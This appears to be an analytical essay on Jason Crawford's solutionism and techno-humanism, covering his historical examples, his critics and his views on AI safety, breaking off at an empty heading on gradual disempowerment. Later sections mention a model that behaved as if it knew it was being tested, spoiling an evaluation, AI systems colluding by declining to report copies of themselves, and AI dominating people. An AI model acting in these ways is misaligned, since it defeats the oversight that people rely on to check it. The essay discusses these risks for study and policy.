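# Jason Crawford's solutionism and techno-humanism

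## Who Jason Crawford is and how his view took shape

Jason Crawford writes about the history and philosophy of technological progress. He is the founder and president of the Roots of Progress Institute, a US nonprofit that trains writers and runs an annual conference. He sums up most of his thought in two terms. He uses "solutionism" to mean fully acknowledging problems while vigorously pursuing solutions to them. By "techno-humanism", a word the historian Yuval Noah Harari had earlier used in a different sense, he means the view that science, technology and industry are good because, and to the extent that, they promote human well-being. On artificial intelligence, he takes a position between people who want to stop its development and people who want to speed it up. He thinks the risks are real and that people should find and solve them while development continues.

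### From software to the study of progress

Crawford came to the subject from engineering. He has a degree in computer science, and according to the Berkman Klein Center's profile *Jason Crawford* he spent 18 years as a software engineer, engineering manager and startup founder. His personal site lists Amazon, Groupon and the logistics company Flexport among his employers. In 2013 he co-founded Fieldbook, the startup that mattered most to him, to build a cross between a spreadsheet and a database. He shut it down after five years. In *Taking the plunge* (2019) he blamed the failure on taking the wrong approach to the product and badly underestimating the resources it would need.

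By then he had a side project, a blog called The Roots of Progress, which he had started in 2017. At first it held little more than his reading notes on how people built the modern world, why it took them so long, and how to keep progress going. In July 2019 it still had only about 50 email subscribers. Then his post on why nobody had invented the bicycle sooner reached the top of Hacker News, a link-sharing site popular with programmers, and he found an audience. That October, at 40, he left the technology industry to write full-time, as he recounts on his page at the institute, *Jason Crawford*. Freethink's author profile, *Jason Crawford*, later listed his newsletter's readership as more than 20,000.

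He turned the blog into a nonprofit in 2021. In the announcement on The Roots of Progress, he set a first-year fundraising goal of $500,000 and reported that donors, including Patrick and John Collison, had already given more than half of it. The EA Forum's entry *The Roots of Progress* also lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and Open Philanthropy as funders. All three have also funded research on catastrophic risks from AI, so Crawford's backers include people who take those risks seriously. In 2026, according to The Roots of Progress newsletter, the nonprofit took on 41 writing fellows and ran a summer programme on medicine for 30 high school students.

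### The progress movement

The progress movement is a loose network of writers, researchers and founders who study and promote scientific, technological and economic progress. It gained a shared name in July 2019, when Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen published *We Need a New Science of Progress* (2019) in The Atlantic. They proposed a discipline, "progress studies", to work out how living standards had risen so far over two centuries and how to speed the process up. The proposal reflects a worry about stagnation. The BBC reported in *Do we need a better understanding of 'progress'?* (2022) that economists from Stanford and MIT had found that spending on research had grown while the output of each researcher had fallen, and some in the movement blame funding bureaucracies that take up nearly half of researchers' time. The reforms Crawford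 lists in *A playbook for the next century of progress* cover laws, institutions and culture. The network's outlets include the magazine Works in Progress, which Collison lists among the responses to the Atlantic article. The network also overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Clara Collier, in a dialogue with Crawford, traced both to a milieu of "California techies crossed with wonky economists" (Collier and Crawford, *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*).

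Not all academics welcomed the newcomers. The economist Diane Coyle (2019) described a "flurry of righteous indignation" among scholars, many of whom pointed out that a vast literature on the subject already existed. This is a fair objection to the claim of novelty, but it matters less for Crawford, whose main aim is persuasion. In *Can a philosophy of progress make more possible?* (2021), he told The Christian Science Monitor that his organisation's most important goal was to inspire the next generation of scientists, engineers and founders.

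### From a magazine essay to a book

An early form of Crawford's view appears in *Progress studies as a moral imperative* (2019), where he argued that progress is real and important but neither automatic nor inevitable. This belief gives him a reason to examine closely what might make progress fail.

He gave this attitude its name in *Why I'm a proud solutionist*, which MIT Technology Review published on 13 July 2021. The recovery from the pandemic prompted the essay. Optimists were listing diseases that new vaccines might soon beat, while pessimists were warning that humanity would never win its evolutionary race against microbes. Crawford also had in mind a disagreement among economists. Robert Gordon forecast the end of high growth in the United States, while Andrew McAfee and Erik Brynjolfsson expected information technology to revive it. Crawford thought optimism or pessimism could be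 rational on a particular question, but that both were too imprecise to serve as a general identity. The essay was not about AI, and when the Monitor profiled him that September, it listed poverty, climate change, pollution, job loss and pandemics as the problems for progress to solve.

Solutionism was about two years old when Crawford wrote *A plea for solutionism on AI safety* (2023). Within a few months, the question of whether AI might kill everyone had moved from the forum LessWrong into the major newspapers, and Crawford urged his fellow technology enthusiasts to take up safety as their own cause. This timing is evidence that he did not devise solutionism to defend the AI industry. It also means that he formed the view on cases like food supply and infectious disease, where people whose solution failed could generally try another. The view does not establish that AI is such a case.

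On 8 July 2024, Crawford promised a full philosophy in *Announcing The Techno-Humanist Manifesto!*, published on The Roots of Progress. He had meant to write a comprehensive history of industrial civilisation first and draw the philosophy from it, but decided that the movement needed a doctrine sooner. He wrote that possibly none of the ideas were original to him, and that the thorough case for them would take another decade or so. He planned to publish the draft in instalments and finish by December 2024, with solutionism as the fifth of eleven chapters. The last chapter appeared on 15 October 2025, according to the dates in his *Manifesto* archive.

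On 29 December 2025 Crawford announced that MIT Press would publish a revised version, which he expected in early 2027 (*The Techno-Humanist Manifesto, wrapup and publishing announcement*). A bookseller now lists it under a new title, *The Progress Manifesto* (2027), with a later release date of 4 May 2027. The listing still uses the 2024 announcement's definition of techno-humanism, so the new title does not seem to reflect a change of view.

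### "Doomers" and "accelerationists"

The same description sets the book against "skeptics and 'doomers'". "Doomer" is an informal and often hostile label for someone who thinks advanced AI is likely to cause catastrophe and often wants to halt it. Opponents use the word more than the people it describes do, and they apply it to different positions. The activist group PauseAI has proposed a treaty to pause AI development worldwide, while others ask only that companies not build AI that humanity could lose control of. This difference matters in *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*.

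An "accelerationist" wants to develop AI as fast as possible and sees most restraint as harmful. Many accelerationists use the word for themselves, especially in the online movement "e/acc", short for effective accelerationism. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who published a manifesto in 2023, is a prominent ally. The term can also be used simply as a description, as when the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, announced a debate in November 2025 and explained that accelerationists see AI "as a force for human progress".

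Crawford used neither label in his 2023 essay. He wrote of pessimism that slides into defeatism, by which he means denying that a solution is possible, and of optimism that slides into complacency, by which he means denying that there is a problem. These terms describe states of mind, which don't always match what people want done about AI. A person might favour a pause because she thinks researchers could solve the problem if they had more time. Others would call her a doomer, but she isn't a defeatist by Crawford's definition.

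### A word with a bad name

"Solutionism" was an insult long before Crawford took it up. According to World Wide Words, a site on the history of English, "solutionist" dates to 1885, and "solutionism" was already a term of derision during the Troubles in Northern Ireland. Evgeny Morozov, a Belarus-born critic of Silicon Valley, made the word famous in *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013). He borrowed it from architecture and urban planning and called it "unabashedly pejorative". He used it to mean the habit of recasting complex social situations as neat problems with computable solutions, or as simple processes that the right algorithm could optimise. A year later, in a passage reproduced by Word Spy, he described Silicon Valley as wanting to handle every problem with "apps, sensors, and feedback loops".

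Morozov objects to how solutionists decide what counts as a problem, whereas plenty of people had already remarked that gadgets seldom fix social problems. Inefficiency, ambiguity and opacity in politics may look like faults to a programmer, but Morozov thinks they are often virtues. He takes higher education as an example, where start-ups were offering online courses in which thousands of students graded one another's work. These courses succeed cheaply if education is the transfer of facts, but if it is training in critical thought, the start-ups have solved a different problem from the one universities work on. Morozov cites Adam Falk, then president of Williams College, who reported that personal contact with professors was the best predictor of students' intellectual success there. Because administrators watch costs, they are still likely to choose the cheaper courses, and support for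 harder reforms then declines. Morozov nevertheless agrees that many of the problems solutionists tackle, including climate change and obesity, demand immediate action.

The word "solutionism" gained some defenders during the pandemic. Late in 2020 the economist Noah Smith argued that scientists, with their vaccines, had succeeded against COVID where politics and culture had failed. Adam Elkus (2020), in *Three Cheers for Solutionism?*, thought the comparison was unfair, because a small group of experts can develop a vaccine away from public quarrels, while social distancing needs the cooperation of millions, and the vaccine rollout would too. But Elkus also found "if only we had the political will" just as naive as "if only we had the right app".

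Crawford's essay followed seven months later. He keeps the confidence that critics had mocked. On his institute page he writes that "whatever problems lie ahead, we can solve them", which is close to Word Spy's dictionary sense of solutionism, the belief that every problem has a solution. In the essay he acknowledges that people had used the word in derision for the belief that technology can fix everything. He agrees that this belief is wrong, and reclaims the word by leaving open what form a solution should take. Morozov contrasts the solutionist with someone who would first ask whether the problem is well described, while Crawford contrasts him with the optimist who plays the problem down and the pessimist who gives up on it.

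Much of Morozov's attack therefore does not apply to Crawford. In the newsletter that announced *Why I'm a proud solutionist*, Crawford also printed part of an interview about why nuclear power had stalled. He attributes this to the technology's wartime origins, years of military control, the anti-war and environmental movements, and rules that guarantee American utilities a rate of return on their costs and so reward them for spending more. He adds that ambitious young engineers went elsewhere, and he does not treat the stall as a neat problem with a computable answer.

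Part of the complaint still applies. In the same interview, Crawford treats public fear of radiation as an overreaction and does not ask whether people who distrust nuclear power might reasonably want something he does not. In the manifesto, he reframes the goal of climate policy as "climate control" and denies that nature has any value of its own. An environmentalist who believes it does would make Morozov's charge against Crawford, that he has changed the problem before solving it.

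Critics still use "solutionism" as a reproach. In the subtitle of his study for Ifri, a French foreign-policy institute, Benjamin Pajot asks whether technological solutionism means real problems and false solutions (Pajot (2025), *Le solutionnisme technologique*). In *Be Aware the Perils of Solutionism in AI Safety*, Yulu Pi (2025) criticises AI safety researchers for presuming that artificial general intelligence will arrive, neglecting the institutional power that shapes their agendas and leaving governance to closed circles of experts. Pi is criticising the research field rather than Crawford, but the objection about presumption also applies to Crawford. In his 2023 essay he asks how to develop safe AI and how to develop AI safely, and in both questions he assumes that development goes ahead. He can defend that assumption by pointing to the benefits he expects, but he cannot defend it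 from solutionism alone, which is a guide to action once people agree on a problem and provides no way to decide what should count as one. For that he needs a standard of value, and in the manifesto he looks for it in human well-being.

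## The argument for solutionism and techno-humanism

Crawford starts by distinguishing how serious a problem is from whether anyone can solve it, two questions that people tend to confuse. Someone can be gloomy about the first and hopeful about the second, so calling her an optimist or a pessimist leaves out half of what she believes. In *Blind optimism is not a cure for blind pessimism*, Crawford adds that complacency and defeatism, the blind forms of optimism and pessimism, both lead to passivity, because complacent people see no need to act and defeatists see no point in it. He turns to history to show what people can achieve by working on problems.

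### The wheat problem

Crawford's main example is Sir William Crookes, a British chemist and physicist. In September 1898, in his inaugural speech as president of the British Association for the Advancement of Science, Crookes warned that the wheat-eating world was running out of food.

In *Address of the President before the British Association*, Crookes counted 516.5 million people who lived on bread, a number that was growing by about 6.5 million a year. He estimated that if every wheat-growing country planted all the land it could, the world would gain some 100 million acres of wheat. At the average yield of 12.7 bushels an acre, this land would feed the growing population until 1931.

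The alternative was to get more from each acre. The existing 163 million acres produced about 2.07 billion bushels, and Crookes expected demand to reach 3.26 billion in thirty years. To meet it, farmers would have to raise the average yield from 12.7 bushels an acre to 20. Crookes used a trial at Rothamsted in England to work out how much fertiliser this would take. For thirteen years researchers grew wheat on a field without manure and harvested an average of 11.9 bushels an acre. For the next thirteen they added 560 pounds of sodium nitrate an acre, along with other minerals, and harvested 36.4. Each extra bushel had taken about 23 pounds of nitrate, so an extra 7.3 bushels on every acre of wheat would take about 12 million tons a year, on top of the 1.25 million that farmers and industry already used. Chile, the only large source, exported 1.2 million. Even on a generous estimate of its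 reserves, the Chilean fields would last no more than four years at the new rate.

Air is mostly nitrogen, but wheat cannot use the gas until something "fixes" it into a compound such as ammonia or nitrate. Crookes called on chemists to do this industrially and suggested using electricity. By 1913 the chemist Fritz Haber and the industrialist Carl Bosch had developed a different process, which combines nitrogen with hydrogen to make ammonia. According to Crawford, this process supplied 36% of the world's nitrogen fertiliser by 1925 and supplies more than 99% today.

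Crawford concludes that Crookes was right both to be alarmed about the problem and to be confident about the solution. He contrasts Crookes with the statistician Robert Giffen, who reviewed Crookes's book *The Wheat Problem*. Giffen advised against precise forecasts and thought it unfortunate that Crookes had attached an interesting idea about nitrogen to an alarmist paper. Within days of the speech, the Spectator had predicted that things would prove "not so black as they are painted".

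The critics predicted 1931 better than Crookes did. By Crawford's own account, farmers harvested a record crop that year, more because they planted extra land, which Crookes had thought unlikely, than because yields rose. Breeders had developed drought-resistant varieties, and tractors had made it profitable to plough poorer land. H. L. Russell, in *Machine Spoils a Prophecy*, observed that the world had suffered "dire distress due to surplus" instead of shortage. Crookes had also defined the problem narrowly, a fault Morozov would recognise. He counted only wheat because he believed no other grain was as good for "muscle and brains", and his critics pointed out that people could eat other foods.

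Crawford replies that the forecast was inexact but the diagnosis was sound, since Chile's nitrate was finite and the world did come to depend on synthetic fertiliser. He seems to be right over the longer run, but the episode is weaker evidence against complacency than he suggests. A reader who ignored Crookes in 1898 would not have faced a wheat famine in 1931, and Crawford does not claim that the speech prompted Haber's or Bosch's work.

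### Ehrlich and Borlaug

Crawford takes his example of defeatism from the 1960s, when world population growth peaked at 2.3% a year. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich and his wife Anne predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. They called for population control, by compulsion if voluntary methods failed. According to the figures Crawford cites in *Ode to Man*, about 3.4 million people died in famines that decade, the lowest total in six decades.

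The plant breeder Norman Borlaug was meanwhile trying to grow more food. He worked in Mexico with money from the Rockefeller Foundation, and his first problem was stem rust, a fungus that can destroy a whole harvest. A few plants sometimes survived an outbreak, so Borlaug and his assistants searched tens of thousands of varieties for resistant ones and crossed them by hand. When farmers fertilised the new wheat, it grew so heavy that it fell over, so Borlaug crossed it with shorter varieties, which also put less of their energy into straw. Each kilogram of nitrogen now produced 20 to 25 extra kilograms of grain, up from 10 with the old wheat. By 1968 Mexican yields had risen from 760 pounds an acre to almost 2,500, and the seeds were succeeding in India and Pakistan.

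Crawford also checks whether falling birth rates could have averted the famines instead. He calculates that if India's birth rate had stayed at its 1960 level, the country would have had only about 10% more people in 1990. The campaigns to lower birth rates did terrible harm. Crawford quotes the journalist Charles Mann, who reports that India sterilised more than 8 million people in 1975 alone, and that many Indian states made water, ration cards and medical care conditional on sterilisation. Crawford holds that Ehrlich's defeatism encouraged this kind of oppression.

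The contrast between the two men is less clear than Crawford suggests. The Ehrlichs had despaired of growing enough food, but they campaigned hard for fewer births, so their pessimism led to bad action more than to passivity. Paul Ehrlich did say in 1970 that once further effort was futile, people might as well look after themselves and their friends, which fits Crawford's description better. Borlaug shared their fear, and in his Nobel lecture he warned of the "Population Monster" and said the world had no room for complacency.

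Borlaug also had results, since harvests in Mexico were already evidence against the Ehrlichs' book when it was published. Crookes thought his solution was "clearly within view" because he knew where the nitrogen was and could sketch a way to fix it. Both men could see roughly what would work, so their success is a good reason to work hard on similar problems, but a much weaker reason for confidence about a problem that nobody knows how to approach.

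### What a list of successes leaves out

Crawford chose cases that ended well, but he would have to count failures too to show how often people solve their problems. His own book contains some. In *The Surrender of the Gods, part 1*, on Roots of Progress, he writes that early hunters drove large animals to extinction around the world, and that famine, plague and war caused civilisations to collapse. He answers that those societies lacked the science, wealth and institutions that people have now. As evidence, he compares three pandemics: the Black Death killed 30% or more of the population it swept through, the influenza of 1918 about 3%, and covid about 0.3%. A trend is better evidence than a few success stories, but the three diseases were not equally deadly, so the figures do not measure human skill alone.

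In other cases people ended a hazard by giving something up. Crawford mentions lead and asbestos, which people had used since antiquity and removed in the 20th century once they understood the harm, and CFCs, the ozone-damaging chemicals that governments agreed to phase out. He counts all of these as victories for human control. His definition of solutionism allows for giving things up, and in *Progress happens because solutions create new problems to solve* he credits law, education and culture as well as engineering.

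Some technical solutions were widely adopted only after governments passed laws. In 1954 the engineer Eugene Houdry demonstrated a small catalytic device that turned combustible fumes into carbon dioxide and water. Carmakers made catalytic converters standard equipment only in 1975, after California and the federal government had passed strict clean-air laws. The engineering was difficult and took years, but by Crawford's account the laws pushed the car companies into intensive research. His record of solved problems therefore includes cases in which governments forced manufacturers to change or abandon a product, and an opponent of a new technology could cite those cases as easily as he does.

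### When a solutionist should stop

Crawford needs a way to tell when giving something up is the right solution. He comes closest to offering one when he contrasts Crookes with Ehrlich. Crookes's alarm depended on facts about land, yields and nitrate, so it could end when those facts changed. Crawford argues that Ehrlich's alarm came from a view of the universe and human nature, which better harvests could not change. In 2009 Ehrlich wrote that perhaps the most serious flaw in his book was that it had been too optimistic.

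The same test applies to hope. A solutionist can explain any failure by saying that people need more time, money or talent. If he always says so, no facts can count against his confidence, just as none could count against Ehrlich's alarm.

Crawford partly answers this when he discusses the side effects of progress. He takes from the physicist David Deutsch the idea that all solutions create new problems, and he asks whether the new problem is a better one to have and whether people can solve it. People expected electricity to replace open flames, but faulty wiring and appliances also started fires. Fire insurers sponsored a testing organisation, Underwriters' Laboratories, which had tested more than 35,000 types of electrical appliance by 1923. Electricity meets both criteria. A technology that left people with a worse problem and no prospect of solving it would fail them, and presumably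 Crawford would want people to give it up.

He also praises some biologists who called for a voluntary moratorium on certain genetic engineering experiments in the 1970s. The moratorium held until experts could agree on safety procedures at the Asilomar conference of 1975. So he accepts a pause that has a stated reason and a condition for ending it. He does not say how long people should fail at a problem before they conclude that they cannot solve it, or who should bear the burden of proof when a failure could be irreversible.

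### Solutions that nobody has found yet

Sceptics doubt that such confidence has any basis. *How to Think about Progress*, excerpted in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, describes trust in technological solutions as "a leap of faith". It uses the term "horizon bias" for the tendency to believe that whatever people can imagine doing with technology is nearly within reach.

In *Problem-solving is fundamental to human nature*, Crawford concedes that no existing technology can sustain growth indefinitely, and that anyone who expects growth to continue is trusting in solutions nobody can yet name. He defends this trust first by pointing to the record of past solutions in navigation, sanitation, crops, engines, medicine and much else. Over the long run, he writes, "blind" optimism would have predicted events better than "sober" pessimism.

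His other defence rests on the number of things people have not tried. Chemists estimate that more than 10⁶⁰ small molecules are possible, and their databases list about 10⁸. Even if 10³² researchers each tested one molecule every nanosecond, they would need more than a hundred billion years to test them all. But a small change to a molecule that works often produces another that works, so a chemist can start with one that works and vary it. Someone who understands why it works can skip most of the search. Crawford's example is a wine yeast called ML01. Genetic engineers gave it a bacterial gene and a gene from another yeast so that it would remove a sour acid by itself, and Crawford thinks nature would never have produced the combination.

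This is a good explanation of why people have not run out of ideas, but it is less helpful with any particular problem. The untried molecules include poisons as well as drugs, and their number does not guarantee that one of them cures a given disease or that a chemist will find it in time. Crookes's warning included a date, and a search that is very likely to succeed eventually can still take too long.

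In *Techno-Optimism*, the philosopher John Danaher defends a more modest position. He accepts that nobody can foresee technology well enough to justify strong optimism, but he thinks it is rational to believe that a good outcome is possible and depends partly on what people do together. He also thinks this belief makes people more likely to bring that outcome about. Danaher's position is enough to justify the work of Crookes and Borlaug, because hunger was coming whether or not they tried to prevent it, and so even a modest chance of success made the attempt worthwhile. With a new technology, people can sometimes choose whether to create the hazard at all. Crawford needs his stronger claim about human problem-solving to justify taking on such a hazard in the expectation of solving it later, and the evidence from selected successes is weakest for that claim.

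### Well-being and agency

Crawford uses techno-humanism's standard, human well-being, to judge whether a new problem is a better one to have. In *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, he bases the philosophy on humanism and agency. He takes his definition of humanism from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who describes its goal as maximising human flourishing, which includes life, health, happiness, freedom and knowledge.

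From the late 1930s to 1959, scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration worked out how to test drugs for toxicity, including how many rats and dogs a study needs. Testing delays new drugs, but Crawford counts the tests as progress by this standard, because people want medicines in order to be healthy, and a poisonous medicine defeats that purpose. He can therefore favour slowing a technology down without thinking that this sacrifices any progress.

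Crawford uses "agency" to mean people's ability to choose their goals and shape their circumstances, and he describes the history of progress as the growth of this ability. Hunter-gatherers ate what they could find and had little choice of work or company, whereas many people now choose where to live, what work to do and whom to marry.

More agency does not always bring more well-being. Crawford calls farming a major leap forward in agency, yet he accepts that the first farmers probably worked harder than hunter-gatherers and were worse nourished. He replies that population growth or a changing climate probably forced people into farming, which he takes to show how little control they had before. He also considers people today who feel adrift among their options or make choices that leave them unfulfilled, but he doesn't blame the expansion of choice. He asks moralists, teachers and parents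 to give better guidance. The advice may be good, but it makes his claim about choice hard to test. If he credits choice when lives go well but blames any bad results on the choosers, no evidence could show that people had too much choice.

### Nature without intrinsic value

In Crawford's humanism, nature has value only in relation to people. In *The Surrender of the Gods, part 2*, on Roots of Progress, he argues that nature is valuable as infrastructure, because people need soil, rivers and an ozone layer, and as a source of beauty. Animals matter, he says, because people sympathise with them. He calls the idea that nature has intrinsic value "incoherent" because nature is not one thing with goals of its own. What is good for the zebra is bad for the lion, and no climate suits both the gila monster and the emperor penguin.

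Crawford therefore disagrees even with allies such as the ecomodernists, who share his enthusiasm for nuclear power and genetically modified crops. The Breakthrough Institute's *An Ecomodernist Manifesto* says that humanity must shrink its impact on the environment to "make more room for nature", but Crawford sees no need for this.

The main objection is that animals have interests even if Crawford is right that nature as a whole has none. A pig can suffer, and its suffering is bad for it whether or not anyone feels sorry for it. Crawford's argument from conflict does not answer this objection, because people's interests conflict too, and he does not conclude that human well-being is an incoherent goal. His view also ties an animal's importance to its popularity. He observes that people care more about polar bears and dolphins than about snakes or shrimp, and on his account nothing further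 could show that they are mistaken.

Crawford admits that many of his colleagues disagree, some because they give moral worth to all sentient experience. They can keep solutionism and change the standard, but they would then have to judge some of his examples differently, because cheaper meat may be progress for people and a disaster for livestock.

### Harari's techno-humanism

Other writers use "techno-humanism" in ways close to Crawford's. Richard Ngo proposed it as a successor to techno-optimism in a 2023 LessWrong essay, *Techno-humanism is techno-optimism for the 21st century*. In *Superagency* (2025), LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Greg Beato recommend a "techno-humanist compass" that would steer AI towards greater human agency.

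In *Homo Deus* (2016), Harari uses the name "techno-humanism" for a creed whose followers believe that *Homo sapiens* has run its historical course, and that people should use technology to create a superior kind of human with an upgraded mind. Crawford, by contrast, celebrates the species as it is and thinks it deserves to spread to the planets and the stars.

Harari thinks techno-humanism, as he describes it, undermines itself. He says humanists treat the human will as the highest authority, so voters decide in politics and customers decide in the market. Techno-humanists would develop technology that can redesign the will. They could not then consult the will about how to redesign it, because the answer would depend on the design they had already chosen.

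This objection is weaker against Crawford, because his final standard is well-being. A woman who lives longer and is ill less often is better off in those respects, however technology has changed her desires. Danaher makes a related point about the claim that people adapt to every improvement. He thinks this may be true of satisfaction, but that extra years of life do not lose their value in the same way.

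The objection does apply to Crawford's appeal to agency. If a company's product shapes what people want, they may have more options than ever but less control over their goals. His remedy for bad choices is better guidance, which assumes that people can still weigh the advice they get. He could reply that manipulation is one more problem to solve, and that agency includes control over one's own desires. But he would then need a way to distinguish desires people form for themselves from desires a technology produces in them, and he could not do that by counting the choices open to them.

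## What Crawford recommends for AI

In his 2023 plea on The Roots of Progress, Crawford asks technology enthusiasts to see safety as an achievement of progress. Before industrialization, people of any age could die suddenly from fire, flood, famine or disease. Technology removed many of these dangers and added new ones, such as boiler explosions, car crashes and radiation, which people then had to learn to control.

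### Safety before the disaster

At first people learned about safety from accidents. The first cars had no seat belts or turn signals, companies sold drugs without testing them, and many X-ray technicians worked without shielding and lost their hands. After each disaster people looked for the cause and fixed it. Crawford calls this a reliable path to safety, but one that worked only after someone had died. It could also be slow. In his history of industrial safety, *How factories were made safe*, he reports that about 220 of every 100,000 full-time workers in the American iron and steel industry died on the job in 1907. By 2019 the rate was 26.3, a fall of almost 90% over 112 years.

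During the 20th century, people began to demand more care in advance. Manufacturers now test drugs before selling them, and companies have tested self-driving cars far more than anyone tested the first cars. Crawford thinks this is rational, because people who no longer expect to die of cholera or in a mine have more to lose from a new hazard. He sees AI safety work as continuing this trend. In 2023, when AI still mostly meant chatbots and image generators, researchers were already testing for harms that had not yet happened.

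Crawford asks the reader to imagine AI controlling planes, power plants, factories and financial markets, where an ordinary software bug could cause a disaster. A reader can accept this argument without worrying about misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing goals other than those its makers or users intended. The argument is persuasive because it assumes so little. However, a reader who does worry about misalignment would want more, since the argument shows that AI in a power plant needs careful engineering but not that the same engineering would control a system with the wrong goals.

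Crawford also complains that concern for safety has become "an obsession". He says it has stunted nuclear power, delayed lifesaving treatments and killed many useful clinical trials. He wants to reform safety culture without abolishing it, but his examples leave it unclear what the reform would look like. He praises the invention of clinical trials, yet he worries about an agency that would demand proof of safety before approving any AI system, which is roughly what drug regulators do. He prefers the American approach to self-driving cars, in which companies release them cautiously and in small steps. That approach suits a technology whose early failures are small enough to learn from.

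Testing in advance also depends on the product behaving the same way after the test, which a pill does but an AI system may not. In *Links and short notes, 2026-02-20*, Crawford reported that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The model had mentioned so often that it might be in a test that Apollo did not think the results were much evidence about its alignment. Crawford also included a warning from Chris Painter, who works on preparing for advanced AI, that AI's abilities were growing faster than researchers' ability to measure them.

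### Four lenses and four levels

Crawford had described what might go wrong with AI in *Four lenses on AI risks*, which he posted to LessWrong on 28 March 2023. Each lens compares AI with something more familiar.

- **Software.** All software has bugs. Developers train AI instead of designing it, so they understand it poorly, and some of its bugs will appear only when people are using it.
- **A complex system.** The financial system can seem stable and then collapse with little warning. AI systems could fail in the same way.
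- **An agent with its own interests.** Anyone who acts through someone else faces a principal–agent problem, because the agent may serve himself. An employee can earn a bonus by meeting his targets while harming the company.
- **A more advanced culture or species.** AI might dominate people as Western empires dominated other societies, or as humans dominate animals.

People control human agents with laws, reputation and limits on power, and Crawford concludes that nobody should give AI more freedom or less scrutiny than they would give a person. He thinks people's fear of extinction from AI probably depends on how far-fetched they find the comparison with a superior species. He admitted that he did not yet have solutions for any of the four problems.

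Crawford's historical evidence is more useful for some of these comparisons than for others. Engineers have long dealt with faulty machines, and lawyers with dishonest agents. But nobody has experience controlling a more intelligent species, and in the cases he mentions, the weaker side usually lost.

In June 2023, Crawford proposed a scale for comparing technologies in *What does it mean for AI to be “safe”?*, also published as *Levels of safety for AI and other technologies*.

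| Level | Who can use it safely | Crawford's examples | What the level would mean for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | The most harmful drugs; arguably the deadliest pathogens and weapons | Even a carefully designed system would kill everyone |
| 2 | Trained professionals | Running a power plant, flying an airliner | A few companies should control it and give access online |
| 3 | Most people, perhaps with a licence | Driving a car, taking prescription drugs | The biggest risk is a terrorist or "mad scientist" |
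| 4 | Anyone | Many household technologies | The whole world would need better security against threats |

Crawford uses the scale to explain why people disagree about whether AI is safe. One person says it is safe because experts can avoid the known pitfalls, while another says it is dangerous because a criminal could misuse it. If AI is at level 2 or 3, both are right. He adds that safety depends on the laws and culture around a technology. The scale clarifies the disagreement but does not help anyone decide which level a new model belongs at. A car stays at the same level for decades, whereas AI developers release more capable systems every few months and may discover a system's level only after building it.

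### Insurance, subsidies and bug bounties

James Babcock asked Crawford about AI risk in a question session on the Progress Forum, listed under *All of James Babcock's Comments + Replies*. Crawford answered that AI safety was a real issue and mostly a job for the technologists and founders who develop and deploy the technology. They also profit from releasing it, so they may need outside incentives to be careful.

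Crawford discussed three such incentives (insurance, subsidies and bug bounties) in July 2023 on a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. The episode, *Jason Crawford on Progress and Risks from AI* (2023), lasts almost an hour and a half. He spends less than three minutes on these incentives, which are suggestions more than a worked-out programme.

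Insurers can give companies a financial reason to be safe by charging careless ones more. But Weil and Arnold (2025), two legal scholars commenting on a Californian policy report, argued that insurance probably won't work without liability, because a company that nobody can sue has little reason to insure itself against harming others. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), the host Daniel Filan objected that if an AI system destroyed the world, it would be too late to sue. Weil agreed. He added that a company's leaders would die too, but that this would give them less reason for caution than the loss of eight billion people and all future civilisation warrants.

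The insurance market is also young. Start-ups such as Armilla AI and Testudo now compete to offer dedicated cover, according to a post from the Institute for Law & AI written by an employee of another such start-up. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the think tank CSIS, describes established insurers as retreating. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers still only learned to price the risk, because they never built a way to verify their customers' security and so push them to improve it.

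Bug bounties are rewards for outsiders who report flaws. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that internal testing will miss some unusual failures, so developers should give people a reason to look for them after release. This fits Crawford's point that some bugs appear only in use. Bounties help when an outsider can find a flaw and the company can fix it before it does serious harm.

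Subsidies could pay for safety work that customers do not reward. Crawford expects the market to solve AI's other problems, because he trusts the money and talent now going into AI to overcome any obstacle. In *AI can dramatically expand human agency*, the first part of the manifesto's eighth chapter, he predicts that developers who run out of training text will find more or build models that need less, and that those who run out of chips will write better algorithms. But companies profit directly from a more capable product, and much less from preventing harm to strangers, so the same money and talent may not go into safety unless someone pays for it.

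### From doing the work to governing it

The chapter also describes what people would do once AI could handle most mental work. At first they would become managers. A programmer would lead a team of virtual programmers, and a writer would edit the work of virtual journalists. When AI could manage those teams too, many more people could run companies, because virtual staff need no recruiting or motivating and never quit. When AI could run the company as well, people would govern it by setting its goals and judging whether it had met them. Crawford writes that humanity would be "the board of directors for the economy and the world".

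Crawford insists that people must actually govern. They should question advice from AI, check facts themselves and replace systems that perform badly. AI systems that act on their own should report regularly and undergo audits, and they should be able to blow the whistle when a person or another AI gives them a dangerous or unethical task. The police would deal with people or AI systems that go rogue. AI systems would also check each other. For example, one could write code and another test it, or several could debate a question in front of a panel of AI judges.

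These checks fail if the systems collude. Crawford thinks collusion is more likely when they are all versions of one model, since an AI might decide not to report a copy of itself, so he wants a variety of models. This conflicts with another benefit he expects, a workforce of identical copies that all perform equally well. Identical copies also share their faults, and a business that picks the best model for every job will get variety only if it deliberately seeks it.

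Crawford has since tried the manager's role himself. In *As we may vibe* (2026), he describes six weeks of directing Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. He made a to-do app, a monitor for his institute's websites and an arithmetic game for his daughter. At first the agent did not write automated tests, a very basic practice, and he had to train it in good habits. He doubted that people without his almost 20 years in technology could have managed an app of any complexity. When three or four agents were working at once, reviewing their work and deciding what they should do next took all his attention.

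He was delighted with the results, but four agents are far fewer than the 100 assistants per person he foresees. He would need AI managers to direct that many, and he would then depend on their reports. Company directors have the same problem, because they learn about a company largely from the executives they are supposed to supervise. Crawford also wants to do some work himself rather than manage AI doing it. In June 2026 he told readers of The Roots of Progress newsletter that he used AI a lot in writing his essays, but not for drafting them.

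### Gradual disempowerment

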